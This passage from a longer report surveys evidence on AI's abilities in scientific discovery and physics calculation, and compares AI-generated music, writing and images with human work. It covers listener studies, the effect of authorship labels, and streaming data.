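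A discovery in nature is harder to assess. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that a team there had already made "essentially the same finding" and had shared the unpublished work with Claude.

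Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. If both accounts are right, two groups found the system independently and Claude's search matched the work of specialists, though that would not make Claude the first to find it. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did, and finding out takes laboratory work.

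The two cases also differ in what counts as success. Anyone with suitable software can substitute Fable's formulas into the conjecture and confirm that they disprove it. A DNA sequence that is missing from the databases may already be known to a laboratory that has not published it, and it may turn out to do nothing interesting.

### Calculating hard results

Most scientific work is less dramatic than this. Physicists, for example, spend much of their time adapting known methods to new cases. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI on 50 such calculations, in fields from fluid flow to black holes. Specialists supplied the problems and had not published the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer.

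One problem is to calculate the Page time of a certain black hole, which physicists use to study how information escapes from black holes. A solver has to find a paper that did a similar calculation in five dimensions, rework its equations for four, and write a program that can solve them despite numerical problems at the end points. The physicist who contributed the problem had co-written the original paper and still needed about a day. Two of the weaker AI systems found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

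Chandra and colleagues ran each system once with web search and once without. The table gives the number of correct final answers out of 50.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost $116 for the whole set, or about $2.30 a problem. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. Web search made little difference, which suggests that the best models have memorised much of the physics literature. A single run on 50 problems leaves some uncertainty, since a system with a true success rate of 90 per cent could get 49 right by luck. Some of the experts had also used AI to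 prepare their solutions, so a few answers may have leaked. Neither point changes the general conclusion that the best systems now calculate about as well as specialists, across far more specialities than any one physicist knows.

No system solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. This task is closer to making a theory than the other 49 because it requires working back from data to a law. But it also depends on a play on words in the question, so little can be concluded from the failures.

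People contributed more here than one would guess from the scores. They chose the problems, made sure each had a definite answer, and in most cases adapted an existing calculation. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach a concrete calculation only late in their work, after they have built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something they can compute. They think this helps explain why AI agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although they had made several in mathematics, where the famous open questions are already precise statements.

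This is a large gap between two scientific fields that use much of the same mathematics. The closest OpenAI has come to a physics breakthrough fits the pattern. On 26 October, according to Enter.co, the company also announced a rigorous proof that certain quantum field theories exist in four dimensions, including the theory of the force that binds quarks. Physicists have used that theory for decades without a mathematical proof that it is well defined.

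### Unevenness in scientific ideas

AI is also uneven at coming up with scientific ideas. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, describes a test of 155 open-ended questions in physics, chemistry, biology, neuroscience, nanoscience and environmental science. For one question, the model must propose an experiment to detect a new fundamental force. The model gives one idea at a time and can see all its earlier answers. Its score is the number of valid ideas it produces before it repeats itself or stops making sense.

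Software converts each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the earlier ones:

novelty = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier idea)

The run ends if novelty falls below 0.15. A second AI model also judges how different each idea is and rates its coherence from 0 to 100, and the run ends if coherence drops below 15.

The Brookhaven researchers tested 19 models, some of them in several versions, and compared the scores with those from a similar test of general creativity. The correlation was 0.76, so models that produced more ideas in general usually produced more scientific ones too. But OpenAI's better models improved at general creativity while levelling off in science, and Anthropic's did relatively well in science. Models also had different strengths within science. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in condensed matter physics and weaker in nanoscience,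 while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering raised its average from about 18 ideas per question to between 31 and 35.

Stronger models also varied more from question to question, producing many ideas on some and very few on others. The researchers treat this as a sign of jaggedness, but some of the variation probably comes from the stronger models' higher averages. A model that averages two ideas per question has less room to vary than one that averages 30, because it cannot produce fewer than zero.

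The paper's title refers to its attempt to exploit these differences by combining models. The simplest method sent each question to whichever model had scored best in that field, and it matched or beat the best single model everywhere. This was guaranteed because the researchers picked the specialists using scores on the same questions. In a more informative experiment, five models each proposed an idea at every step and another model chose one. This group beat every individual model in both science and general creativity, though it used far more computation. Variety alone was not enough, since a group of models from five different companies did worse than the best single model.

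These results show that the models produce ideas unevenly, but they are weak evidence of the ideas' quality. Nobody carried out the proposed experiments, and the minimum coherence score was very low, at 15 out of 100. A system could do well by listing 40 mediocre experiments, though a scientist may need only one good one. The models were also from the 2025 generation, well behind those that produced the proofs.

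### Asking the right question

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks choosing the question matters most. At a summit in February 2026, he said the arrival of AGI would coincide with "true creativity" (Observer, 2026). In science, this means a system could formulate the right questions and hypotheses as well as solve a conjecture. He regards formulating the right questions as the difference between great scientists and good ones. The Riemann proof does not meet that criterion because Riemann posed the question.

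According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis has also proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to test whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The date suits the test because much of what the theory drew on was already known. Einstein had realised that a person in a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Nobody had yet put these together and described gravity as the curvature of space and time.

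The cut-off prevents a model from remembering the answer, which matters because models have memorised so much of the physics literature. But the test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so a system might fail for lack of training data. The prompt could also reveal much of the discovery. Asking for a theory of gravity in which space is curved supplies the hardest part, and even mentioning Mercury and acceleration together is a strong hint. Passing would be impressive, but nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed, so failing would not show that a system is worse than a good scientist.

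*Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (Scientific Reports, March 2025) describes an earlier, similar experiment in biology. A generative AI system acted as the scientist in a computer-supported genetics laboratory and was asked to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by forming a hypothesis, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It made only incremental discoveries. It did not produce truly original hypotheses or detect anomalies in its results, and it was overconfident that it had succeeded.

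The Riemann proof and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 were not incremental advances, so "only incremental" is no longer accurate as a general verdict on AI. The study's narrower conclusion has held up better. It found that AI was good at discovery where people had already represented the field's knowledge or where it could draw on what scientists knew. Mathematics is the clearest case of such a field, and its proof checkers also give AI companies an automatic signal to train on. The year's major proofs answered questions that people had asked, so they do not show that a current system would do any better at forming an original hypothesis in genetics. Testing that would require repeating the study's experiment with a current system.

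Chandra and colleagues offer more recent evidence, though only from their own experience. When they asked AI agents for new physics problems, the agents dwelt on details that a physicist would probably find dull. The agents were also poor at a common research skill, noticing that a problem is too hard and switching to an easier one that is still interesting. Sumner's session with Claude is a partial counterexample, since Claude started with the Riemann hypothesis and produced a weaker result that was within reach. Long proofs require many such choices about what to try to prove next, so AI must already be able to pose useful small questions, but it is much less clear that it can pose the large ones that give a field its direction.

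By the end of 2026, there is little doubt that AI can prove major conjectures and carry out expert calculations. It can also find unknown mathematical objects, but its record of finding unknown things in nature rests on a disputed case. There is no comparable success with new questions and theories. Paturi believes that people will go on shaping the frontier of research, while Impagliazzo is less confident and has no idea what research will look like in a year. The best evidence against Paturi's view would be a question that first came from an AI system and that specialists then thought worth years of their own work.

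## How AI music, writing and images compare with human work

Music can't be checked the way a proof can, so researchers judge its effect by asking listeners about it or measuring their physical responses. The results depend heavily on which response they study. Someone can recognise that a piece is sad without feeling sad, and can be moved by a piece they don't much like. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 studies of listeners and distinguishes the emotion a piece conveys, the emotion a listener feels, how much the listener likes it, and any lasting attachment to it. Most of the studies use short excerpts and measure only the first three. Results that seem to conflict often concern different responses.

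### Measuring what listeners feel

The most direct way to measure the emotions a piece elicits is a checklist. The Geneva Music-Induced Affect Checklist lists 14 classes of feeling, such as "moved, touched" and "energetic, lively", and listeners rate how strongly they felt each one from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Other researchers ask people to rate only valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how stirred up they felt). Many also ask which of two pieces a listener preferred, or which better produced a particular emotion.

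Bodily signals don't rely on people describing their feelings accurately. Pupils widen with arousal, and sweat lowers the skin's electrical resistance. But pupils also widen when people concentrate or encounter something new, so a wide pupil cannot show whether a listener was moved or puzzled.

### Preferred music and effective music

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, asked listeners about both preference and effectiveness, and the results for the two differed. The 152 participants heard two pairs of minute-long instrumental pieces, one pair meant to calm them and the other to invigorate them. In each pair, a producer at the wellness music company Myndstream made one piece, and Suno, a commercial music generator, made the other from the same brief. One group saw correct AI and human labels,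 another saw the labels swapped, and a third saw none.

Across all groups, listeners judged the human piece better at producing the intended emotion in 58.9 per cent of comparisons, and the AI piece better in 33.9 per cent. Yet they preferred the AI piece in 51.2 per cent of comparisons and the human piece in 43.1 per cent. The remaining answers favoured neither.

Both results can hold because a listener can like one piece more but find another better at producing its intended effect. A runner, for example, may prefer a ballad to a dance track but find the dance track more helpful on a hill. Listeners preferred the human piece in about 43 of every 100 comparisons, and in 89 per cent of those they also found it more effective. That accounts for about 38 of the 59 comparisons in which they found the human piece more effective. In the other 21, they preferred the AI piece or had no preference.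 Among listeners who preferred the AI piece, only 54.8 per cent also found it more effective.

The group without labels gives the best comparison of the sounds themselves, and its answers differed sharply between calm and upbeat music:

| Listeners without labels | Calm pair | Upbeat pair |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI piece | 68.6% | 39.2% |
| Found the AI piece more effective | 51.0% | 11.8% |

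Averaged over the two pairs, about 54 per cent of listeners who heard the music without labels preferred the AI music, but 31 per cent found it more effective, so labels did not cause the gap between preference and effectiveness. On the checklist, too, these listeners felt more "energetic, lively" after the human upbeat piece than after the AI one, but about equally "relaxed, peaceful" after the two calm pieces.

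The experiment had only one AI piece of each kind, too few to conclude that AI can soothe people but not excite them. The human upbeat piece was also faster, at about 105 beats a minute against 91, which alone might explain why people found it livelier. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri used Suno's first output unedited, and they collected their data in September 2024, two years before the mathematical results of late 2026. One of them worked for Myndstream during the study, though the other handled the data and analysis independently.

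The human music was also modest. Myndstream made it in-house as functional music, and nobody would expect it to rival a great artist's work. Listeners' average rating for "moved, touched" after the calm pieces was 2.48 out of 5, between "somewhat" and "moderately". Because neither the AI music nor the human music moved listeners very much, the test cannot show which is better at moving people deeply.

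Listeners who were given no labels also formed beliefs about who had made each piece. About 80 per cent thought the calm piece by a human was made by AI, and nearly everyone who preferred the AI calm piece thought a person had made it. Beliefs about authorship therefore still influence listeners when the labels are removed.

### Recognising rage and grief

Another experiment did compare AI with famous composers, but it tested only whether people could recognise an emotion. In *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*, Qi, Song and Yu (2026) played instrumental excerpts to 283 Chinese students without musical training. Half the excerpts came from composers such as Beethoven, Chopin and Vivaldi, and half from Suno V3, a 2024 model. The students did not know which excerpts were AI-generated, and chose the emotion they heard from a list of eight.

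| Intended emotion | Correct for human music | Correct for AI music |
|---|---|---|
| Rage | 78.4% | 53.0% |
| Ecstasy | 63.6% | 42.1% |
| Terror | 63.6% | 46.6% |
| Grief | 92.2% | 88.0% |

The difference for grief was small enough to be due to chance. This resembles the split between calm and upbeat music, since grief is the quietest of the four emotions. Students also heard the AI music meant to convey ecstasy as milder than the human music. When they could choose between ecstasy, joy and serenity, 25.8 per cent picked serenity for the AI music and 1.4 per cent for the human music.

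There are reasons to doubt the exact figures. Qi and colleagues chose the 16 AI excerpts from 80 candidates, and in a trial, at least 80 per cent of 30 other students recognised the intended emotion in each excerpt. In the main experiment, recognition fell to around half for three of the four emotions. This drop is larger than the gaps between AI and human music, and Qi and colleagues do not explain it. Their list of human works also wrongly credits Chopin's first Ballade to Liszt and Liszt's *Dante Symphony* to Boris Tchaikovsky.

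Other evidence on lively music is mixed. He and Sun describe an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which 22 people judged clips from three AI systems. The listeners recognised "energetic" music more accurately than "peaceful" or "sluggish" music, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were worse at conveying excitement. The experiment included no human music for comparison. In another experiment, by Chen and Collins, 101 people found it hard to tell AI from human Japanese pop but judged the human excerpts more emotionally intense. AI music may well be weaker at strong emotion, but there are too few experiments to say whether high energy is the reason.

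### Signals from the body

*Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025) measured bodily responses to soundtracks. The 88 participants watched the same 14 short videos, including a wildlife documentary, a trailer for a dark film and an advertisement for ice cream. One group heard human-composed film music matched to each video's emotional ratings. The other two groups heard music from the generator Stable Audio, one made from detailed prompts about content and style and the other from simple emotion ratings.

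Listeners' pupils averaged 4.20 millimetres with the human music, 4.37 with AI music from detailed prompts and 4.31 with AI music from simple ones. Listeners also reported more arousal with the two kinds of AI music (5.40 and 5.56 out of 9) than with the human music (4.93). How pleasant they felt barely differed. On their face, these results suggest that AI music had at least as strong an effect as human music.

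The skin measurements complicate that reading. Skin resistance, which normally rises as arousal falls, was highest for AI music made from detailed prompts and lowest for AI music made from simple ones. Blinking differed between the two kinds of AI music, but neither differed significantly from the human music. Listeners found the human soundtracks more familiar, and Fišer and colleagues suggest that AI music widened pupils because it took more effort to process.

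Skin resistance also varies widely from person to person. In the group that heard human music, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so a few people with dry hands could have changed the result. The analysis seems to treat each person's 14 responses as if they came from 14 different people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Participants heard the music while watching videos, so much of what they felt may have come from the pictures.

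### Telling AI songs from human ones

In a survey that Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer (2025), 9,000 adults in eight countries heard two AI music tracks and one human track, and 97 per cent failed to tell them apart. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human track came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

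Deezer does not explain the scoring. If people had to classify all three tracks correctly, pure guessing would fail 87.5 per cent of the time, so a 97 per cent failure rate would be much less striking. People would also have done worse than chance, so something about these tracks must have misled them. Perhaps a 1970 recording sounds odd to modern listeners. The survey covered 9,000 people but tested only one human song.

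*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more careful test with 308 listeners. It paired AI songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit with songs that independent artists had recorded before such generators existed. When the pairs were random, listeners identified the AI song 53 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar in style and sound, they were right 66 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent if the songs had lyrics. Similar pairs are probably easier because differences in genre don't distract listeners from the voice and production. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better.

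It is therefore too strong to say that people can't tell AI songs from human ones, at least for songs from 2023 to early 2025. Listeners might also recognize an AI song and still prefer it, so detection tests don't measure quality. In a study by Grötschla and colleagues, cited by Figueiredo and colleagues, listeners generally preferred AI songs to independent artists' songs of similar description.

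Carnegie Mellon University's *As AI-Generated Music Advances, Humans Still Lead in Creativity, CMU Research Finds* describes an experiment in which 140 musically trained people each composed a 15-second melody on a small keyboard. A randomly selected group could generate tunes with Udio, another AI music service, for inspiration. This group's melodies were slower and had fewer notes, and other listeners judged them less creative. The university gives no ratings, so the size of the effect is unclear. People wrote all the melodies, so despite the headline, the experiment tested how AI affects composers and doesn't show how creative Udio's own music is.

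### Newer models and stronger feelings

Most experiments that compared AI music with human music used generators from 2024 or earlier, so their results probably understate what AI music can do now. *YuE2* (2026), a September paper on a new music model, provides indirect evidence of improvement. Experts compared songs from one version of the model, which kept one of every eight songs it generated, with songs from successive versions of Suno. Overall, they preferred YuE2 to Suno v4.5, were almost evenly divided between YuE2 and v5, and preferred v6 to YuE2. Suno's later versions therefore seem clearly better than its earlier ones.

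Some evaluations of AI music compare AI systems only with each other. In *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), 50 raters with experience of making music preferred Qwen-Music's songs to those of Suno v5.5 in 50.3 per cent of blind comparisons, effectively a tie. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes websites where the public votes on pairs of songs from competing systems. Developers can learn from such votes which generator is ahead, but not how close any generator is to a good songwriter.

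The 18 studies in He and Sun's review also don't list strong responses, such as chills or tears, as outcomes. Typical experiments are unlikely to produce these responses because a 30-second clip of unfamiliar music rarely moves people that much. Researchers who study chills often ask people to bring music that already affects them, because the feeling depends partly on memory and repeated listening. People have had little time to form attachments to recent AI songs, so a fair test would need to give them weeks or months with new songs by both AI and humans. He and Sun conclude that research has not established whether AI music can create deeper attachment.

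### Poems and stories

AI poetry has been compared blind with the work of great poets, though such tests are hard to interpret. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, compared poems by ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath, with the first poems ChatGPT 3.5 produced when asked to write in each poet's style. The 1,634 readers, who were not poetry experts, correctly identified the author as human or AI only 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

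Few people would conclude that a 2022 chatbot was a better poet than Eliot. Porter and Machery think readers liked the AI poems because they were simpler, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence from a machine. If so, a quick rating by casual readers mostly measures how easy a poem is to enjoy at first sight. Likewise, if ordinary listeners preferred an AI song to a great artist's after one hearing, that would not show that the AI song was as good.

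Expert readers have been much more critical of AI writing. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked experienced writers to judge short stories with 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity. Stories by professionals passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by the language models of the time.

A later experiment found a way to reverse the experts' verdict. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had graduates of creative writing programmes and three leading AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. A group of 159 readers, some of them experts, compared the passages without knowing who wrote them. When the models worked from instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers were divided.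 The experts' odds ratio for preferring the AI passages on writing quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on each author's complete works. Experts now preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. Fine-tuning worked largely because it removed habits that readers associate with AI, such as frequent clichés. Some of the weakness in AI prose therefore comes from how companies train their chatbots to write by default, and further training can remove it.

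The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has an explanation for lifeless AI prose that fits part of this evidence. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), he argues that a ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred. The AI has to fill in the rest, either with something like an average of what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative. The passages that experts disliked resemble the first option, and the fine-tuned passages that they preferred resemble the second.

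The experts' preference is evidence against the idea that readers can always tell when a text has no human author. It is weaker evidence against Chiang's charge that AI writing is derivative, because the task was to imitate an established author's style. A 450-word passage is also too short to test much of what makes fiction hard, such as developing a character or building to a satisfying ending.

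Another common complaint is sameness, which blind tests of single passages miss. Writers who take ideas from AI tend to produce stories that readers enjoy more but that also resemble one another more. Someone who reads twenty of these stories may find them lifeless, even if each would win a comparison on its own.

### Images

In the 1960s, the engineer Michael Noll programmed a computer to imitate Piet Mondrian's *Composition with Lines*, and people often could not tell the copy from the painting, according to Figueiredo and colleagues. Noll's program placed short black bars partly at random and had no general artistic ability, so passing for human work in one narrow style is weak evidence of skill.

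In a much broader test by the blogger Scott Alexander, about 11,000 people sorted 50 pictures in many styles into human and AI work (*How Did You Do on the AI Art Turing Test?*, 2024). The median score was 60 per cent, and professional artists averaged 66 per cent. Six of the ten pictures people liked most were by AI, including the top two.

Alexander left out AI pictures with obvious flaws, so the test compared carefully selected AI images with human art. An artist Alexander consulted still found fault with them. In one picture of an ancient gate, the ornament looked elaborate from a distance but followed no design up close. Experts made a similar complaint about AI prose, which suggests that trained viewers and readers are less impressed because they notice whether there is a reason for the details.

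### Different standards for science and art

AI looks further behind in the arts than in science partly because people test it differently. The Riemann proof and the experiment by Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri are near opposites:

| | Riemann proof | Music experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Claude, November 2026 | Suno, September 2024 |
| Human help | A leading mathematician, for about six weeks | A short written brief |
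| Attempts | As many as it took | One per piece |
| What counted | The single success | Average reactions |

AI music should be judged by the best song anyone has made with it, just as failed proofs don't count against a successful one. In Sumner's session, for example, Claude's 650 failed ideas did not count against its partial result.

Selecting the best of many AI outputs can make a large difference. In an invented example, an AI system's songs average 5.5 out of 10 for how much they move people, with a standard deviation of 1, while great artists' songs average 8. If the AI songs' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 should score about 8.7, which is 3.2 standard deviations above their average.

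But someone has to find that song, and if their judgement correlates only 0.5 with other listeners' reactions, the expected gain is half as large and the chosen song scores about 7.1. Generating more songs helps less than generating more proofs, because Lean can pick out a correct proof from any number of wrong ones and songwriting has no equivalent. Human artists select too. A songwriter may discard dozens of drafts, and the public hears only what is left.

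Different standards explain only part of the contrast. In the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had one attempt at each of 50 problems and solved 49, so its result did not depend on picking the best of many attempts. AI music has no comparable record against top professionals, mostly because nobody has run the test. A fair test would give two gifted songwriters six weeks each, one with the best generator of 2026 and one without it. Listeners would then listen to both sets of songs for a few months and report which songs, if any, had made them cry.

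## Whether emotional impact depends on who made the work

Anyone running such a test would have to decide whether to tell listeners which songs AI had helped to make, and that decision could change the result. A listener who learns that nobody lived through the heartbreak in a ballad may stop being moved by it. If so, AI's apparent weakness in music is partly a fact about audiences:

1. Part of a song's impact comes from what listeners believe about its maker.
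2. Better sound cannot change the fact that an AI made the song.
3. So part of the gap between AI songs and human songs is not a lack of capability.

Experiments support the first premise, though the effects are mostly small. The second premise is true but supports the argument less than it seems to, because listeners respond to what they believe about a song's origin, and better sound can change that belief.

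### What a label changes

In the experiment by Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, an average of 39 per cent of listeners preferred the AI piece when it was correctly labelled, and 61 per cent preferred it when the labels were swapped so that it was presented as human-made. The recordings were the same, so the labels probably account for most of the difference.

Labels mattered much less when listeners judged which piece better produced the intended emotion. They chose the human piece 61 per cent of the time with correct labels and 53 per cent with swapped labels, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In this experiment, listeners preferred the human pieces because of the label, but judged them more effective mostly because of the music itself.

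In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) studied whether people imagine a story while they listen, a common way of finding meaning in music without words. In their first study, 99 US adults heard six one-minute pieces by composers such as Beethoven and Debussy, played by software so that they could plausibly be AI work. The listeners guessed whether a human or a computer had composed each piece and rated their confidence, giving a score from −100 (certainly a computer) to 100 (certainly a human). Among people who imagined stories for only some of the pieces, those that prompted a story averaged 25 and those that did not averaged −17. This could mean that belief in a human composer encourages stories, or that a vivid story persuades people that a human wrote the music.

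In a second study, Wu and Holmes played four of the pieces and four AI imitations to another 300 people, with "human" and "AI" labels assigned at random. Listeners imagined a story for 57 per cent of the human-labelled pieces and 50 per cent of the AI-labelled ones, and rated their engagement with the stories at 3.42 and 3.23 out of 6. Whether a human or an AI had actually composed the piece made no significant difference. Ratings of how enjoyable and moving the music was followed the same pattern. Listeners also sensed less intention to communicate in the AI-labelled pieces, and Wu and Holmes suspect that this explains the labels' effect.

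The effect on engagement is only about a sixth of a standard deviation. In two earlier experiments, which had fewer participants or fewer pieces, Wu and Holmes used longer descriptions of how the AI had worked. The effects were in the same direction, but most were not statistically significant.

Labels also affect what people will pay. For *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) played human and AI songs to 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music, and told only some of them which was which. Listeners who were not told slightly preferred the AI songs and valued them as highly as the human ones. Disclosure made listeners less keen to hear an AI song again and lowered the price they would pay for it. In ProMarket, the three economists write that pop listeners accounted for most of the drop. In a smaller experiment with 425 people and only electronic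 dance music, the economists found no such drop, whether or not the songs had vocals.

*AI composer bias* (2022), by Shank and colleagues, reports that labelling electronic music as AI-composed did not affect how much listeners liked it. But listeners liked classical excerpts less when they thought AI had composed them, according to He and Sun. The genres may differ because people expect electronic music to come from a machine.

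Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe ran three experiments for *Liking Without Endorsing*. When asked in general terms, 88 per cent of consumers preferred human-made music, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026). After listening to a song for up to a minute, people rated it as highly when it was labelled as AI-made as when it was labelled as human-made. But they were still 15 to 25 per cent less willing to endorse the song labelled as AI-made, for example by replaying or sharing it.

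Poe's explanation is that people like the music but "don't want to be seen liking it". That explains a reluctance to share the music better than a reluctance to replay it, since people can replay it in private. Perhaps listeners have less reason to return to a song that no person made. An experiment that stops after the first minute of listening would miss the effect, whatever its cause.

### Results that point the other way

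An AI label can also make people respond more warmly. *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which Chia, Hartanto and Tong played eight AI-generated pop songs to 64 university students in Singapore. The researchers credited four randomly chosen songs to invented humans, such as Victoria Moore, and the other four to invented AI composers, such as TuneSoft. The students reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy when a song was credited to AI.

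This is evidence against a universal penalty, but it is compatible with the first premise, since a belief about the maker still changed what people felt. The students may have been impressed that a machine could write a catchy chorus. The sample was small, and the researchers excluded 26 of the original 90 participants for guessing the study's purpose or not paying attention. Every song came from the prompt "pop genre, happy and chill", so the result may not apply to sad songs, where listeners might care more whether the maker had felt sad.

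*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025), a larger experiment, seems at first to confirm the penalty. In it, 178 people each rated 18 excerpts from a set of 76 AI tracks. The listeners were in three groups, each given a different account of where the music came from.

| What the researchers told listeners | Liking (1 to 5) | Emotional intensity (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
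| AI composed the music | 2.88 | 23.4 |
| The music came from film soundtracks | 3.18 | 28.8 |
| Some was by AI and some by humans | 2.87 | 21.9 |

These averages make the difference look more certain than it is, because a few people who rate everything highly can raise their group's average. When Stammer and colleagues allowed for this and for listeners' personalities and attitudes to AI, the soundtrack group's lead over the AI group shrank to 0.21 points for liking and 3.5 for intensity, and neither lead was statistically significant. They conclude that attitudes to AI, more than the label, explain the original difference.

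That conclusion seems too strong. Participants were assigned to groups at random, and the groups did not differ significantly in personal characteristics, so attitudes can't easily explain why one group gave higher ratings. The 95 per cent confidence interval for liking runs from −0.02 to 0.43, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than the original 0.30. The experiment was too small to decide between them. It also compared more than human and AI authorship, because the word "soundtrack" may bring film scenes to mind.

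Listeners had a much clearer preference between the two generators, liking Suno's tracks 0.59 points more than Stable Audio's. The choice of generator mattered at least twice as much as the label.

*Know Your Author* (2026) reports no reliable average effect of AI labels on readers' evaluations of short stories, but readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label. Those who liked AI showed little or no penalty. The label also led readers to assume that less time had gone into the story, and those who assumed this enjoyed it less. About one reader in seven forgot the label. Edelblum and Poe, by contrast, found that a penalty for AI poetry persisted after people read the poems.

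Beliefs about the maker can therefore change how people respond, usually by a modest amount and not always downwards. But labelling a piece only as "human" gives listeners no particular person to care about. *Moral echoes*, a study of how creators' humanity and morality affect responses to music, notes that many of people's most cherished musical experiences involve a deep feeling of human connection. The main theories of musical emotion also give empathy a central role. Fans who have followed a singer through a divorce and a comeback have a connection to that person that strangers judging a one-minute piano clip lack, so these experiments may understate how much the maker matters to people who love a song.

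### Uploads, streams and Xania Monet

Listening at home might seem better evidence of attachment. In spring 2026, AI tracks made up about 44 per cent of daily uploads to Deezer but less than 3 per cent of streams, according to KIOS's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. Deezer judged most of those streams fraudulent, probably played by bots to collect royalties. Real people's listening to AI music therefore made up less than 1.5 per cent of all streams. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) gives similar figures for Apple, where AI tracks made up about a third of monthly uploads but less than 0.5 per cent of listening.

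Comparing AI songs' share of uploads with their share of streams exaggerates how little people want them. Uploads are new tracks, while streams include decades of older music. Suppose the past year's uploads account for 10 per cent of all listening (an invented figure). If AI songs were 44 per cent of those uploads and as popular as the rest, they would get only 4.4 per cent of streams. One person can also upload thousands of AI songs without listening to them, so their average popularity is a poor guide to the best of them.

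AI's share of uploads to Deezer has continued to grow. It was 34 per cent in November 2025, when Deezer published its first survey on AI music. It passed half in July 2026 (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*).

Platforms also make AI songs harder to find. Deezer leaves fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, playlists and charts, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*. Tidal plans to delete about 29 million such tracks by the end of the year. Barmack writes that Spotify will keep AI artists out of its recommendations, but *My Deezer Year 2026*, a December news item, describes Spotify as only labelling them. Low listening figures for AI songs therefore partly reflect company policy.

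The best-known AI performer is Xania Monet, an R&B singer invented by Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet in Mississippi. Jones pastes her poems into Suno, adds instructions about style and sometimes generates many versions before she likes one (Stereogum, *Creator Of Billboard-Charting AI Artist Xania Monet Reveals Herself*). In 2025, the song "How Was I Supposed to Know?" made Monet the first AI artist on a Billboard radio chart (Luminate, *2025 Year End Music Report*, 2026). It had almost 12.5 million Spotify plays by March 2026 (El País, *Xania Monet canta, pero no existe*, 2026). Monet's songs together had 125 million streams worldwide in 2025 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Music streams hit 5 trillion in 2025*, 2026).

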